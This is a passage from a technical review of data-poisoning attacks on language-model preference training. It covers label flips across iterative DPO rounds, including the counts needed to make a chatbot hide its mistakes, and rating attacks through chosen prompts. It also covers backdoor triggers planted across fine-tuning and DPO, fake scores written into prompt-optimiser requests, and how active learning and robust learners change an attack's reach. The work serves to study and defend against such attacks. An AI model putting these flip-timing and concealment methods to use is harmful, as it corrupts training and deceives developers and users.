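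Rare behaviours are also harder to attack, because an attacker can flip a label only if the behaviour appears in one of the answers being compared. If 1% of answers show it, about 2% of pairs contain at least one example. If one answer in a million does, a run with 100,000 pairs will probably contain none. Learners that deliberately explore unusual answers give both the attacker and honest labellers more chances to label such behaviours.

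Language models also generalise from one prompt to another, which can help or hinder the attacker. Yang and colleagues assume that the false rewards belong to the set of functions the learner considers. This assumption holds in the grid world, where every move in every cell can have its own reward, but it often fails when rewards are weighted sums of features. If the attacker gives zero reward to enough different answers to cover all the features, every weight has to be zero, so the target's reward is zero too. P2R might then discard all its reward functions, which would alert the developer. But if a suitable false reward function exists, the attacker may need to corrupt only a few judgments, since the learner infers the rest.

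| Condition | In the bandit and grid-world attacks | In language model training | What changes for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite options | Ten arms or 605 moves | A practically unlimited number of answers | It has to promote a kind of answer and can't eliminate rivals one by one |
| Repeated queries | Hundreds of comparisons of a pair, or trillions in the R-P2R test | Often one label for each pair | One flip settles a pair's record, but the same pair may never return |
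| Fixed preferences | True win rates or rewards stay the same | Labels on old texts stay valid, but the model keeps writing new ones | Earlier flips may matter less as the answers change |
| Exploration | The learner tests the options, then mostly stops testing the losers | The model mainly samples answers it already finds likely | Common behaviours are easier to promote than rare ones |
| Pull towards a reference policy | None | Depends on β and on how often the reference is replaced | A bare majority of labels may not be enough |
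| Generalisation between prompts | None between separate tallies or table entries | Shared parameters link all the answers | False labels can spread to other prompts, and so can honest ones |

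## False labels across rounds of iterative DPO and live user feedback

Iterative DPO can carry the effect of false labels from one round into the next, so an attacker might make a rare behaviour common over several rounds. Honest labels in later rounds counteract this, and simple arithmetic shows which effect should be stronger under given conditions. Experiments so far cover only parts of the process, and most use false data chosen before training starts.

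### What one flip does to the gradient

A log-linear policy gives an answer y a probability proportional to e^(θ·ψ(y)), where ψ(y) holds the answer's fixed features and training adjusts only the weights θ. For a pair with winner w and loser l, let v = ψ(w) − ψ(l), and let z be the implicit reward margin by which the model puts the winner ahead. The gradient of the DPO loss on that pair is −β(1 − σ(z))v. Flipping the label changes the gradient to βσ(z)v, so the shift is

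βσ(z)v + β(1 − σ(z))v = βv

The gradient weights of a true and a false label always add up to 1, such as 0.05 and 0.95 when z = 3, so the change in the gradient from flipping a label does not depend on z. Because the model parameters θ affect the gradient only through z, a flip shifts the gradient by the same amount however well the model has learned the pair.

Yang and colleagues use this identity to plan attacks on fixed datasets. The attacker computes the gradient g that honest labels would produce at the target weights, then looks for flips whose shifts cancel it. Each shift has length at most 2β, because the feature vectors have length at most 1, so an attack needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips. Finding the smallest set of flips is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. In a small test on 50 comparisons from Reddit, with a target built to be reachable with seven flips, a greedy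 search found the same seven in about 0.14 milliseconds.

If only two behaviours matter, the identity gives an exact count. Suppose m pairs contain one answer of each kind and honest labels favour the target behaviour in a share h of them. To raise the behaviour's log-odds by D relative to the reference, the attacker needs

m(σ(βD) − h)

flips. With m = 1,980 and h = 0.2, raising a behaviour from 1% to 50% takes 818 flips if β = 0.1 and 1,564 if β = 1. Yang and colleagues point out that a smaller β weakens each flip, so cancelling a given gradient may take more flips. But the gradient at the target shrinks too, and in this example the smaller β nearly halves the number. (Their version of DPO also has a separate penalty for moving the weights away from the reference. If that penalty is strong, a small β can raise the number of flips after all.)

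In a neural network, the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities replaces the fixed vector v, and this difference changes as the network trains. An attacker with the current weights can still compute the shift, but an annotator without them can't. For log-linear policies, the identity also supports defences such as Yang and colleagues' Trim-K, which removes the pairs whose flips would shift the gradient most.

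### Two behaviours over several rounds

Suppose a chatbot hides its mistakes 1% of the time and admits them otherwise. Each round of iterative DPO uses 100,000 new pairs of answers. The chance that a pair contains one answer of each kind is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 1.98%, which gives 1,980 mixed pairs. Honest labellers favour hiding the mistake in 20% of them. The attacker reverses half of the labels that favour admission, a total of 792, which raises the 20% to 60%.

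The exact DPO solution adds logit(0.6)/β to the reference model's log-odds of hiding the mistake, where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)). Since logit(0.6) is about 0.405, the odds of hiding it grow by a factor of 1.5 if β = 1 and by a factor of about 58 if β = 0.1. Pairs in which both answers hide the mistake, or both admit it, don't affect these odds.

The table shows how the attack progresses when the developer trains only on the new pairs and replaces the reference model after every round. Each percentage is for the model that generates that round's pairs.

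| Round | Hiding, β = 1 | Flips, β = 1 | Hiding, β = 0.1 | Flips, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 792 | 1.0% | 792 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 1,176 | 36.8% | 18,608 |
| 3 | 2.2% | 1,738 | 97.1% | 2,246 |
| 4 | 3.3% | 2,550 | 99.95% | 41 |
| 6 | 7.1% | 5,293 | Over 99.99% | Under 1 |
| 8 | 14.7% | 10,042 | Over 99.99% | Under 1 |
| 10 | 28.0% | 16,118 | Over 99.99% | Under 1 |
| 12 | 46.6% | 19,909 | Over 99.99% | Under 1 |

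With β = 1, the model hides 56.7% of its mistakes after the twelfth round. By then the attacker has flipped about 100,400 of 1.2 million labels, or 8.4%. With β = 0.1, the model hides 97.1% of its mistakes after just two rounds and 19,400 flips.

The attacker always falsifies 40% of the labels on mixed pairs, so the number of false labels rises and falls with the number of mixed pairs. It peaks at 20,000 per round, a fifth of all labels, when the two behaviours are equally common. An attack that begins with fewer than one false label in a hundred becomes much more visible as it succeeds. The first bandit attacks in this field instead become less visible as they succeed, because the learner soon stops comparing the target with its rivals.

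If the developer keeps the original reference, the behaviour stops growing after the first round. The exact solution depends only on the reference and the latest labels, so the model stays at 1.5% if β = 1 and at 36.8% if β = 0.1, however many rounds the attacker corrupts. To keep it there, the attacker must still flip 1,176 or 18,608 labels per round, respectively. Real training usually stops short of the exact solution, so with a fixed reference the behaviour might grow for a few rounds before it levels off. With a new reference each round, the behaviour would probably grow more slowly than in the table.

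### When the attack stops

Honest labels favour hiding only 20% of the time, so with β = 1 and an updated reference, each honest round divides the odds of hiding by four. After twelve attacked rounds, four honest rounds lower the share of hiding from 56.7% to 24.7%, 7.6%, 2.0% and 0.5%. One honest round undoes about 3.4 attacked rounds because the honest labels' 20% is much further from an even split than the attacker's 60%.

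An attacked round still leaves the odds six times as high as an honest round would have. Later honest rounds shrink the odds by the same factor whether or not the model was attacked, so the attacked model's odds stay higher by a factor of six for each corrupted round. If the developer instead keeps the original reference model and trains only on new pairs, one honest round removes the whole difference.

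Keeping old labels makes little difference if the attack was short. Suppose β = 0.1, the reference is fixed, and the developer refits to all the labels after each round. One attacked round raises hiding to 36.8%, which increases the number of mixed pairs in the next batch to about 46,500. If honest labellers judge all of them, the combined share of labels favouring hiding is 21.6%, close to the honest 20%.

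With β = 0.1 and an updated reference, the attacker can prevent this correction by attacking for two more rounds. After two attacked rounds, honest labellers still see about 5,600 mixed pairs, and one honest round cuts hiding to 0.003%. After four, a batch of 100,000 pairs contains only about two mixed pairs, so honest labellers have almost no opportunity to vote against hiding. The behaviour is then almost as hard to remove as an item that a ranking algorithm has permanently placed first. The third and fourth rounds together take only 2,287 flips.

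Honest labellers can get the same protection by voting first. With β = 0.1, a single honest round at the start reduces hiding to about one answer in 100 million, so an attacker who arrives in the second round has no mixed pairs to flip. With β = 1, the same attacker would still have about 500. Real models are unlikely to reach such extremes, because the odds differ from prompt to prompt and training stops early. Still, the example suggests that attackers gain a lot from taking part in the first rounds, as they do in ranking.

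### Choosing when to flip

The steady 60% attack wastes flips because it makes mixed pairs more common long before the attacker needs the behaviour to be common. With β = 1 and an updated reference, the attacker can instead keep the rate of hiding at 1% for eleven rounds by flipping 594 labels per round, which makes the vote on mixed pairs even. In the twelfth round, the attacker flips 1,569 labels so that hiding wins 99.2% of the mixed pairs, which raises the rate of hiding to 56.7%. This attack takes about 8,100 flips in total, one twelfth as many as the steady attack needs for the same result.

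The attacker needs to know when the last round will be but doesn't need to follow the model's progress, so in this example the developer's timetable is more useful to the attacker than the tally of votes. A labelling platform may know the timetable, but an ordinary user probably doesn't. The sudden attack also requires one round of training to change the odds by a factor of 130, which a cautious developer's settings may not allow. A near-unanimous vote for hiding mistakes would also look unusual to anyone who checked.

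An adaptive attacker can count the votes and produce an even split every time, which helps most when β is small. A fixed rule that produces an even split on average will typically miss it by about 1.1 percentage points on 1,980 pairs. With β = 1, a miss of that size changes the odds by about 5%. With β = 0.1, it changes them by a factor of about 1.6, and over eleven rounds such errors compound to a factor of about four. Counting votes therefore gives the attacker better control of the model, but it hardly reduces the number of flips needed.

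### Users who choose their own prompts

An attacker who writes the prompt can avoid waiting for the rare behaviour by wording a request so that the model is about equally likely to give a true or a false answer. In the chatbot example, raising the chance of the target behaviour from 1% to 50% would make mixed pairs about 25 times as common.

Hillel and colleagues at MIT and IBM tested this kind of attack in 2025 and revised the study in 2026. Their attacker controls only the prompts and the ratings. The attacker wants the model to give the false answer often enough to reward it, but not every time, because rewarding what the model always does teaches it little. The study trains the model with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs.

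Most experiments use Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and the revision adds Qwen 2.5-7B. For comparison, some experiments give the attacker privileged access, meaning the attacker can put any text into the training data as the model's answer. Each test question has one true and one false option, and the table shows how often the trained Zephyr model gave the false option the higher probability.

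| Test | Training examples | False share | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals, privileged access | 2,000 | 10% | 5% | 97% |
| Invented animals, elicited answers | 2,000 | 10% | 5% | 51% |
| Invented animals, elicited answers with an ordinary question added | 2,000 | 10% | 5% | 65% |
| False financial news | 3,000 | 33% | 27% | 85% |
| False financial news | 11,000 | 9% | 32% | 73% |
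| Insecure code | 5,000 | 40% | 0–3% | 53% |

The attack is much weaker without privileged access, because the model has to generalize from an unusual request to ordinary questions. Adding an ordinary question to the request makes the two more similar. Still, 200 upvotes made the model favour the false claim in about half to two thirds of the questions. If the model gives the false answer half the time, collecting 200 upvotes takes about 400 attempts, which one person could make by hand. The code attack used about 2,000 examples of false feedback.

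Hillel and colleagues report that adding clean examples does little to neutralise the attack. Raising their number from 2,000 to 10,000 lowered the false-news attack's success rate only from 85% to 73%. But these examples came from a dataset that Zephyr had already trained on and were unrelated to the false headlines, so they diluted the attack without contradicting the false claims. In a live service, some users would ask about the same events, see the false answer and vote it down.

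General ability hardly changed. On TinyMMLU, a short multiple-choice test of knowledge, the model scored 63.2% before the privileged attack, 62.9% after it, and about 60% after the other attacks. The evidence is weaker for free-form writing. When the researchers tested open-ended answers, with GPT-4o as the judge, they cut the learning rate to a fifth of its usual value to stop the model from collapsing, and a multiple-choice test could miss that kind of damage.

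The weakness doesn't seem to be specific to KTO. In the 2026 revision, Hillel and colleagues repeat the basic experiments with DPO, using the same base model and amounts of data, and report that the effects persist under both methods.

The study simulates only one update. A script assembles the examples and ratings, and the model trains on them. No user sees the updated model, no honest ratings follow, and the attacker never adjusts to what the model has learned. The results therefore show that ratings alone can plant a false claim, but not whether later honest feedback would remove it or more false ratings would spread it further.

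Some users already reward bad answers without meaning to corrupt training. In logs of real chatbot conversations, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found users who gave positive feedback to encourage the model to perform harmful tasks. A company that trains on such feedback can't assume that every rating it considers honest will counteract an attacker's false ratings.

### False data in successive stages

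Developers usually train a language model first with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate example answers, and then with preference training. In DPO, the fine-tuned model becomes the reference policy, so the effects of false data in the first stage can carry over to the second. The same can happen between rounds of iterative DPO.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, attacked both stages. They planted a backdoor, which makes the model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret phrase. In the fine-tuning data, they added the phrase to some harmful requests and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. In the preference data, they added the phrase to some prompts and flipped the labels. For Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model, the attack succeeded on the following shares of test prompts that contained the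 phrase:

| Refusal examples corrupted in fine-tuning | Preference pairs corrupted in DPO | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

When 2% of the refusals were corrupted, the backdoor succeeded over 90% of the time before preference training, but DPO with clean labels reduced that to about zero. A developer who tested the model at that point would think the backdoor was gone. But the earlier corruption made false DPO labels more effective.

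Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a fixed budget between the stages works better than using it all in one. But their two percentages can't be added to give a common budget, because one is a share of the 4,500 refusals in the fine-tuning data and the other is a share of the preference pairs. For the refusals, 0.5% is only about 23 examples. The combined attack also reached high success sooner during DPO than the attack on preferences alone.

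The two-behaviour model would predict much of this. A corrupted reference model starts with higher odds of the behaviour that the false labels favour, so training on the same false labels makes that behaviour more common than it would be starting from a clean reference. Correct labels can lower the odds until the behaviour is too rare to notice.

When preference training used a reward model, the attacker had to attack both the fine-tuning stage and the reward model. Flipping 5% of the reward model's labels had almost no effect on its own, and the same was true of the fine-tuning attack. Together, they worked on larger models but not on Qwen3 1.7B. Adding a clean DPO stage between the two attacks suppressed the first backdoor so much that the later label flips couldn't revive it. Clean training can therefore have a lasting protective effect if there is enough of it before the next attack.

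These stages use different methods in succession rather than repeating the same one. The experimenters also chose the corrupted examples at random before training, so the corruption did not adapt to the model's progress.

### Repeated rounds with fixed false data

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to an attack over several rounds. The attacker wants a model to praise or criticise a chosen company or group, and adds new pairs to the preference data instead of flipping existing ones. The added pairs made up 1% of one dataset and nearly 5% of another, and some of the planted answers also went into the fine-tuning data.

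The corrupted reward model then guided three rounds of best-of-N training. For each prompt, the language model wrote 32 answers, the reward model picked the best, and the language model trained on the picked answers. In most cases, a single round could double the frequency of the planted behaviour. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded in 18 of 24 cases, where success meant that the behaviour had become more frequent and appeared in at least 10% of answers. In ten of the twelve cases where the attacker wanted praise, the praise appeared in at least 95% of answers.

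The behaviour can spread this quickly because the best of 32 answers can be one the model rarely gives. If 1% of answers show the behaviour and the reward model always ranks such an answer first, the selected answer shows it for 27.5% of prompts in the first round and for nearly all of them in the second. The real reward models were less reliable, but the behaviour's starting frequency still mattered. The attack succeeded in every case where the fine-tuned model already showed the behaviour in more than 5.3% of its samples.

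Baumgärtner and colleagues trained the reward model only once. Nobody labelled the new answers between rounds, so honest labellers could not counteract the false labels. The experiment shows that a training loop can amplify false labels introduced at the start, but the attacker had no decisions to make after that.

### False scores in prompt optimisers

A prompt optimiser improves a system's written instructions without changing the model's weights. The system answers a batch of requests using the current instructions, the optimiser receives scores for the answers, and it asks a language model to write better instructions. The system uses these to answer the next batch, so false feedback can influence every later step.

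*Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ran the optimiser for 50 steps with ten requests in each. GPT-4.1 both answered the requests and rewrote the instructions. The paper measured how often the system complied with harmful requests not used in the optimisation. The table gives the rate at the start and the highest rate at any later step.

| Feedback during optimisation | At the start | At the worst step |
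|---|---|---|
| Honest helpfulness scores | 7% | 5% |
| Honest correctness scores | 8% | 27% |
| Harmfulness scores passed off as helpfulness | 7% | 54% |
| Honest helpfulness scores, with fake scores written into the requests | 7% | 30% |
| The same attack, with 90% of requests from a mostly harmless dataset | 8% | 18% |
| Honest correctness scores, with fake scores written into the requests | 8% | 56% |

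Harmful requests did no damage when the system received unmanipulated helpfulness scores. The optimiser wrote safer instructions in response, perhaps because the helpfulness scores also rewarded harmlessness. With correctness scores, the same requests made the system less safe even without false feedback. The choice of score therefore affects how much harm an attacker can do.

The fake-score attack doesn't need access to the scoring system. The attacker adds a fake high score to the text of requests likely to produce harmful answers, and a fake low score to the others. The optimiser treats these as real feedback. Clearly marking where each request begins and ends reduced the worst rate from 30% to 15%, with no loss in helpfulness.

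Taking the worst of 50 steps makes the attacks look stronger than an average would. Compliance with harmful requests rose in only 44% to 59% of steps, so the system didn't become steadily worse. The test with mostly harmless requests also lacks a matching run without fake scores, so some of its increase may have another cause.

Unlike the MIT experiment, this is a true feedback loop, and false feedback steered it. But the optimiser received scores rather than preference labels, and the attackers followed fixed rules. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could probe the system beforehand to learn which requests produce harmful answers. They leave attacks that exploit the repeated steps to future work.

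### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare adaptive and fixed label flips over several rounds of preference training. Based on the two-behaviour model, timing could matter more than close observation, but that model assumes that every round reaches the exact solution and that the same odds apply to every prompt. Both assumptions could fail for a language model.

A suitable experiment could start from a small open model and run eight rounds of DPO, with new pairs from the current model in each round. A fixed reward model would supply the honest labels, so the experimenters could count every flip. They would give three attackers the same total number of flips:

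- **A fixed-rule attacker** reverses the same share of unfavourable labels on the target behaviour in every round.
- **An adaptive attacker** sees the current votes and the model's behaviour, and decides how many labels to flip in each round.
- **A replaying attacker** sees only the pairs and their labels. In a new run with different random samples, it repeats the number of flips that the adaptive attacker made in each round.

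Comparing the replaying attacker with the adaptive one shows how much of the adaptive attacker's success comes from a good timetable and how much from watching the run. If the replaying attacker does as well, an outsider could learn the timetable from a practice run on a similar model and would gain little from access to the real one. If it does much worse, the adaptive attacker must be using information about the particular run.

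The experimenters would need to repeat the comparison with a fixed and an updated reference, several values of β, and delays before the attacker sees the new model. They should also add honest rounds after the attack, because a behaviour that disappears at once is a much smaller threat than one that honest labellers can no longer find. With β = 0.1 and about 2,000 mixed pairs, chance can change the odds by half in a single round, so each condition would need many runs.

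## How choosing informative questions changes the weight of a false label

In the iterative DPO examples, labellers judged whatever pairs the model produced. Some learners instead choose which pairs to ask about, so that each label is more informative. A false label can then do more damage too, but how much depends on the rule for selecting pairs. Spreading questions evenly can make a neglected preference harder to falsify. If the rule drops a question once the learner is confident, an early error can become permanent.

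### Rules for choosing the next pair

Uncertainty sampling, the simplest rule, picks the pair whose predicted result is closest to 50%. But a prediction of 50% can mean either that the two answers are equally good or that the learner lacks data, and another label helps much more in the second case. Disagreement rules separate the two cases by fitting several models to the same labels and picking pairs where their predictions differ. The Preference-to-Reward interface uses this kind of test.

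Expected-information rules measure how much information a label is expected to give the learner. One of them, BALD, subtracts the average uncertainty of the individual models from the uncertainty of their averaged prediction. If one model predicts 90% and another 10%, the average is 50%, which has 1 bit of uncertainty. Each model has 0.47 bits, so a label is expected to provide 0.53 bits of information. If both models predict 50%, the expected information is zero.

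Optimal design plans a set of comparisons that together cover every way answers can differ. Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that the usual designs waste labels on pairs whose winner is already clear. Their rule takes the half-width of the confidence interval around a pair's estimated lead, subtracts the size of the lead, and picks the pair with the largest result. A lead of 2 ± 1.5 scores −0.5 and a lead of 0.2 ± 0.6 scores 0.4, so the rule picks the second pair although its interval is narrower. Suppose there are 20 unrelated pairs, 19 with a true lead of 1 and one with a lead of 0.1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a standard design needs about 2,000 labels to find every winner, while Zhao and Jun's rule needs about 120, roughly 100 of them for the near-tie.

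Near-ties seem less useful for training language models. According to *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), researchers have mostly designed methods for choosing pairs to learn preferences or a reward model. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested how the chosen pairs affect later training. They collected answers from 30 open models, used each selection rule to pick one pair per prompt, and had an AI judge label it. They then trained a language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model on each dataset. The table shows the gain in average benchmark score over the untrained base model. Differences under 0.008 (DPO) or 0.02 (reward model) may be noise.

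| Rule | Pair it picks | Gain after DPO | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The least certain result | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two answers that may be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | A probable best and a probable worst answer | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

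DPO worked best on pairs with a wide gap in quality. The last two rules did better with 5,000 to 10,000 labels than random selection did with 60,000.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection in online DPO, where all the candidate answers come from the current model. Their rule picks the prompts with the highest entropy and then the pairs with the largest implicit reward margin. On models of up to seven billion parameters, it won no more comparisons than random selection did and each cycle took about 20 times as long, though it prevented some collapses in the weakest model. Asghari and colleagues, by contrast, achieved a tenfold saving in labels with an uncertainty rule, so the value of active selection seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

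### How far one flip moves the estimate

Suppose a learner scores answers by their features, as RCDB does, but counts every label equally. With θ for the feature weights, v for the difference between the two answers' features and y for the label (1 if the first answer won, 0 if not), training finds the θ that makes this sum over all labels zero:

Σ (σ(θ·v) − y) v = 0

A flip leaves the sum off by v, and the weights then have to move until it is zero again. The following matrix describes how quickly the sum changes with θ:

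H = Σ σ′(θ·v) v vᵀ

Here σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve, which is ¼ for an even contest and close to 0 for a one-sided one. H is known as the Fisher information matrix, and it measures how much the learner already knows in each direction. A small move Δθ changes the sum by about HΔθ, so a flip moves the weights by about

Δθ ≈ ± H⁻¹v

and moves the predicted log-odds of that same pair by about vᵀH⁻¹v.

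This last quantity is also approximately the variance of the learner's estimate for the pair. A rule that picks the pair with the least certain estimate therefore picks the pair for which flipping the label moves the estimate most.

Suppose 1,000 comparisons are spread evenly over 20 directions, each pair differs in only one direction, and the two options in each pair are almost equally likely to win. Each direction has 50 comparisons and an information value of 50 × ¼ = 12.5, so flipping one label shifts the log-odds by 1/12.5, or 0.08. A direction with only five comparisons has an information value of 1.25, so a flip shifts the log-odds by 0.8. Counting wins directly gives nearly the same answer. Changing 25 wins out of 50 to 26 raises the estimated win rate from 50% to 52%, while changing two wins out of five to three raises it from 40% to 60%.

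An attacker doesn't have to know H to benefit from this. If the learner uses an uncertainty rule, its request for a label is a sign that the label will strongly influence what it learns. An attacker with a fixed rule of flipping every label on the target behaviour will therefore corrupt many influential pairs without tracking the learner's state. RCDB counters this by giving uncertain pairs less weight.

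### Fewer labels, more evenly spread

The first labels in a new direction carry the most weight, but each further label there reduces the weight of all of them. A rule that keeps querying the least-known direction therefore spreads the evidence more evenly. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a 1960 theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz that limits the influence of any comparison under a D-optimal design. For n near-even comparisons in d directions, the theorem implies that flipping one label shifts the log-odds by at most about 4d/n, or 0.08 with 1,000 comparisons and 20 directions.

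The average shift over those comparisons is also 4d/n under any selection rule, because the sum of σ′ × vᵀH⁻¹v over all labels equals d. For a given number of labels, the rule can change only how influence is distributed among them.

Random selection often spreads labels unevenly across different kinds of pairs. Suppose one kind of difference appears in 0.5% of pairs and another in 20%, and honest labellers favour one side 70% of the time in both. A random sample of 1,000 pairs contains about five of the first kind, where one or two flipped labels reverse the majority, and about 200 of the second, where it takes 41. With 50 labels on each, reversing either majority takes 11 flips, so even coverage makes the rare preference harder to reverse and the common one easier.

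Active learning makes each flipped label more powerful mainly because developers can collect fewer labels. If it cuts the 1,000 comparisons to 100, each of the 20 directions has five labels, and each flip shifts the log-odds by 0.8 instead of 0.08. An attacker who needs to falsify a given share of the data also needs only a tenth as many flips.

### Flips that look like honest disagreement

A flipped label on a near-tie is very hard to detect, even by asking a second labeller. If honest labellers prefer one answer 55% of the time, two of them disagree about the pair 49.5% of the time. If an attacker reverses the first label, the chance that a second honest labeller disagrees with it rises only to 50.5%. On a pair that splits 95 to 5, the same flip raises the chance of disagreement from 9.5% to 90.5%.

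Reversing a near-tie also takes few flipped labels. If the better answer wins 55 of 100 comparisons, flipping six of those wins puts it behind. The direct harm is small, since 45% of honest labellers preferred the other answer.

The indirect harm can be larger, because a pair can be nearly tied when two strong preferences cancel out. Suppose one answer is more accurate and the other more flattering, and labellers value both qualities equally. A label flipped in favour of the flattering answer lowers the learned weight on accuracy and raises the weight on flattery. If the learner has 50 other comparisons that test accuracy alone and 50 that test flattery alone, each weight moves by about 0.1 from 1. The change also affects pairs that were not nearly tied, such as a plain answer and an equally accurate but flattering one.

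Rules such as DRTS and DeltaUCB, which select pairs with wide gaps in quality, make it harder for attackers to hide false labels. A false label on such a pair contradicts what most people would say, so a second opinion will usually expose it.

### When the learner stops asking

Early flips can do lasting damage if they make the learner confident enough to move on. Suppose the learner stops asking about a pair once its win rate differs from 50% by more than a simple 95% margin, √(ln 40/(2n)) for n labels. If honest labellers favour one answer 70% of the time, the learner usually needs about 47 labels before it stops. If an attacker makes that answer lose every time, the learner stops after eight labels, confident of the wrong result, and the attacker has to flip about six of them.

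If the learner kept asking, about 21 honest labels would be enough to restore the right majority. The effect of an attack therefore depends on which way it pushes the estimate. An uncertainty rule asks more questions about a comparison when flipped labels make a clear preference look like a tie, so honest labellers get more chances to correct the error. If the flips instead make the learner confident in the wrong answer, the rule asks about other comparisons.

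Honest people can mislead a learner in the same way by changing their minds. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) simulated people whose views settled only after some early questions about moral choices, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. It compared random questions with BALD and with a rule that picks the pair closest to the learner's decision boundary. When the cases had few features, BALD recovered well and soon overtook random questions. With many features and a drastic change of view, both active rules did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse, because their choices still depended on the outdated answers. An attacker, unlike these simulated people, could choose errors that are harder to recover from.

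### Attacks on classifiers that choose their examples

The best-known experiments on attacking active learning concern classifiers, which sort single items into categories. The attackers alter or add inputs, but the labels remain correct. These experiments test whether an attacker can exploit the query rule, but they don't measure the effect of flipped preferences.

Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, trained a simple classifier on a pool of about 200 examples, first artificial points in two dimensions and then handwritten fives and sixes. Before each question, the attacker added one example exactly on the classifier's current boundary, where uncertainty sampling would pick it. The attacker knew the training data and the boundary, and chose the example that would teach the classifier least.

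Under pure uncertainty sampling, the learner picked the attacker's example every time. On the artificial points, this reduced accuracy for the first 15 questions, but the classifier later recovered. Recovery took much longer on the digits. Miller and colleagues suggest that false labels would probably have made the damage last.

They then tested mixed selection. With probability p, the learner picked the example with the highest expected benefit to the classifier, and otherwise it used uncertainty sampling. Under attack, accuracy improved as p rose from 0.25 to 0.75. Without an attack, the value of p made little difference. Always picking the example with the highest expected benefit led to a worse final classifier, partly because it tended to pick too many examples from one class. Random selection also withstood the attack, but it ended up less accurate than the mixtures on the artificial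 points. The averages come from only ten trials.

*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on larger image classifiers. The attacker hides a faint pattern in images from one category, then adjusts the images until the current model is very uncertain about them. The learner picks these images, a labeller labels them correctly, and the model learns to associate the pattern with the category. Later, the attacker can add the pattern to any image to make the model misclassify it.

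The paper reports success rates of up to 94% with 0.5% to 1% of the pool poisoned. That figure comes from photographs of house numbers, and the query rule contributed little to it. With 1% of the pool poisoned, the attack already succeeded 74% to 84% of the time when the learner picked images at random. The rule mattered more on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, with 0.5% poisoned:

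| Query rule | Poisoned images selected | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6% | 16.4% |
| Smallest gap between the top two categories | 35.5% | 30.0% |
| Highest entropy | 89.4% | 43.7% |
| Lowest confidence in the top category | 95.8% | 48.2% |

The last rule selected 11 times as many poisoned images as random selection did, but the attack succeeded only three times as often. The rule selected nearly all of those poisoned images in the first of ten rounds, because retraining changed which images the model was uncertain about.

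The attacker also needed access to the learner's model. When Zhi and colleagues designed the images using a different model, the learner selected them no more often than random selection would. This requirement may not protect preference learning, because an attacker who flips labels receives the pairs the learner has already selected and doesn't have to predict them.

### Guarantees against false labels

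*Corruption Robust Active Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) analyzes classifiers that choose which examples to have labeled and receive some false labels. It starts with a standard method that keeps a list of possible classifiers and requests a label only when they would label an example differently. If an attacker corrupts all the early labels and then stops, the method can delete the best classifier from its list and never recover. A learner that sees every label recovers, because the false ones become a shrinking share of its data.

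If corruption stays at or below an eighth of the examples at every checkpoint, a slightly more lenient rule for deleting classifiers is enough. For other cases, Chen and colleagues propose CALruption, which never deletes a classifier. It requests each label with a probability that depends on how good the competing classifiers seem, so a classifier that looks bad can still influence which labels are requested. The method needs only about C extra labels, where C is the total corruption, and corruption adds about C/n to the final error over n examples. With a million examples and C = 1,000, that is 0.1 percentage points, ignoring constant factors.

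However, the constants are so large that, with 100 possible classifiers and a 5% failure probability, CALruption requests a label for at least the first half a million examples. The theorem also covers only an attacker who chooses all the corruption before the run begins. Like Versatile-DB, CALruption gives extra weight to the labels it rarely requests, so an attacker who sees the questions could wait to corrupt those.

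*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) allows the attacker to react to the learner's questions. The attacker can corrupt a share η of a pool of m examples, and all of the corrupted examples may fall among the learner's first ηm questions. The learner therefore keeps every classifier that has made at most ηm mistakes so far, and requests a label only when these classifiers disagree. It never drops the right classifier, and it makes a firm prediction only where all the remaining classifiers agree.

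The learner needs about θ(ηm + d) labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d measures the complexity of the set of classifiers and θ measures how widely classifiers close to the right one disagree. With m = 100,000 examples, θ = 5 and d = 20, guarding against a corruption rate of η = 0.1% takes about 600 labels. Guarding against 5% takes about 25,000, and guarding against 20% takes about 100,000, which is every label.

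Balcan and colleagues also consider a weaker attacker, who corrupts the pool without knowing the learner's random choices. With the smallest pool that suffices for the guarantee, guarding against the stronger attacker, who follows the learner's questions, increases the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor.

The result doesn't carry over directly to preference learning, because it assumes that honest labels never contradict the right classifier. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that scores 1 higher than its rival still loses 27% of honest comparisons. The learner would count those losses as mistakes and soon drop even a perfect set of scores unless it tolerated far more mistakes.

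### Mixing in random questions

Adding random questions gives a learner a chance to return to pairs it has stopped asking about. If a quarter of all questions are random, a learner that needs 10,000 chosen questions also asks 3,333 random ones, which means a third more labels. The increase may be smaller in practice, since the learner also learns from the random labels. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, random labels were as useful as actively chosen ones, and choosing them took far less computation.

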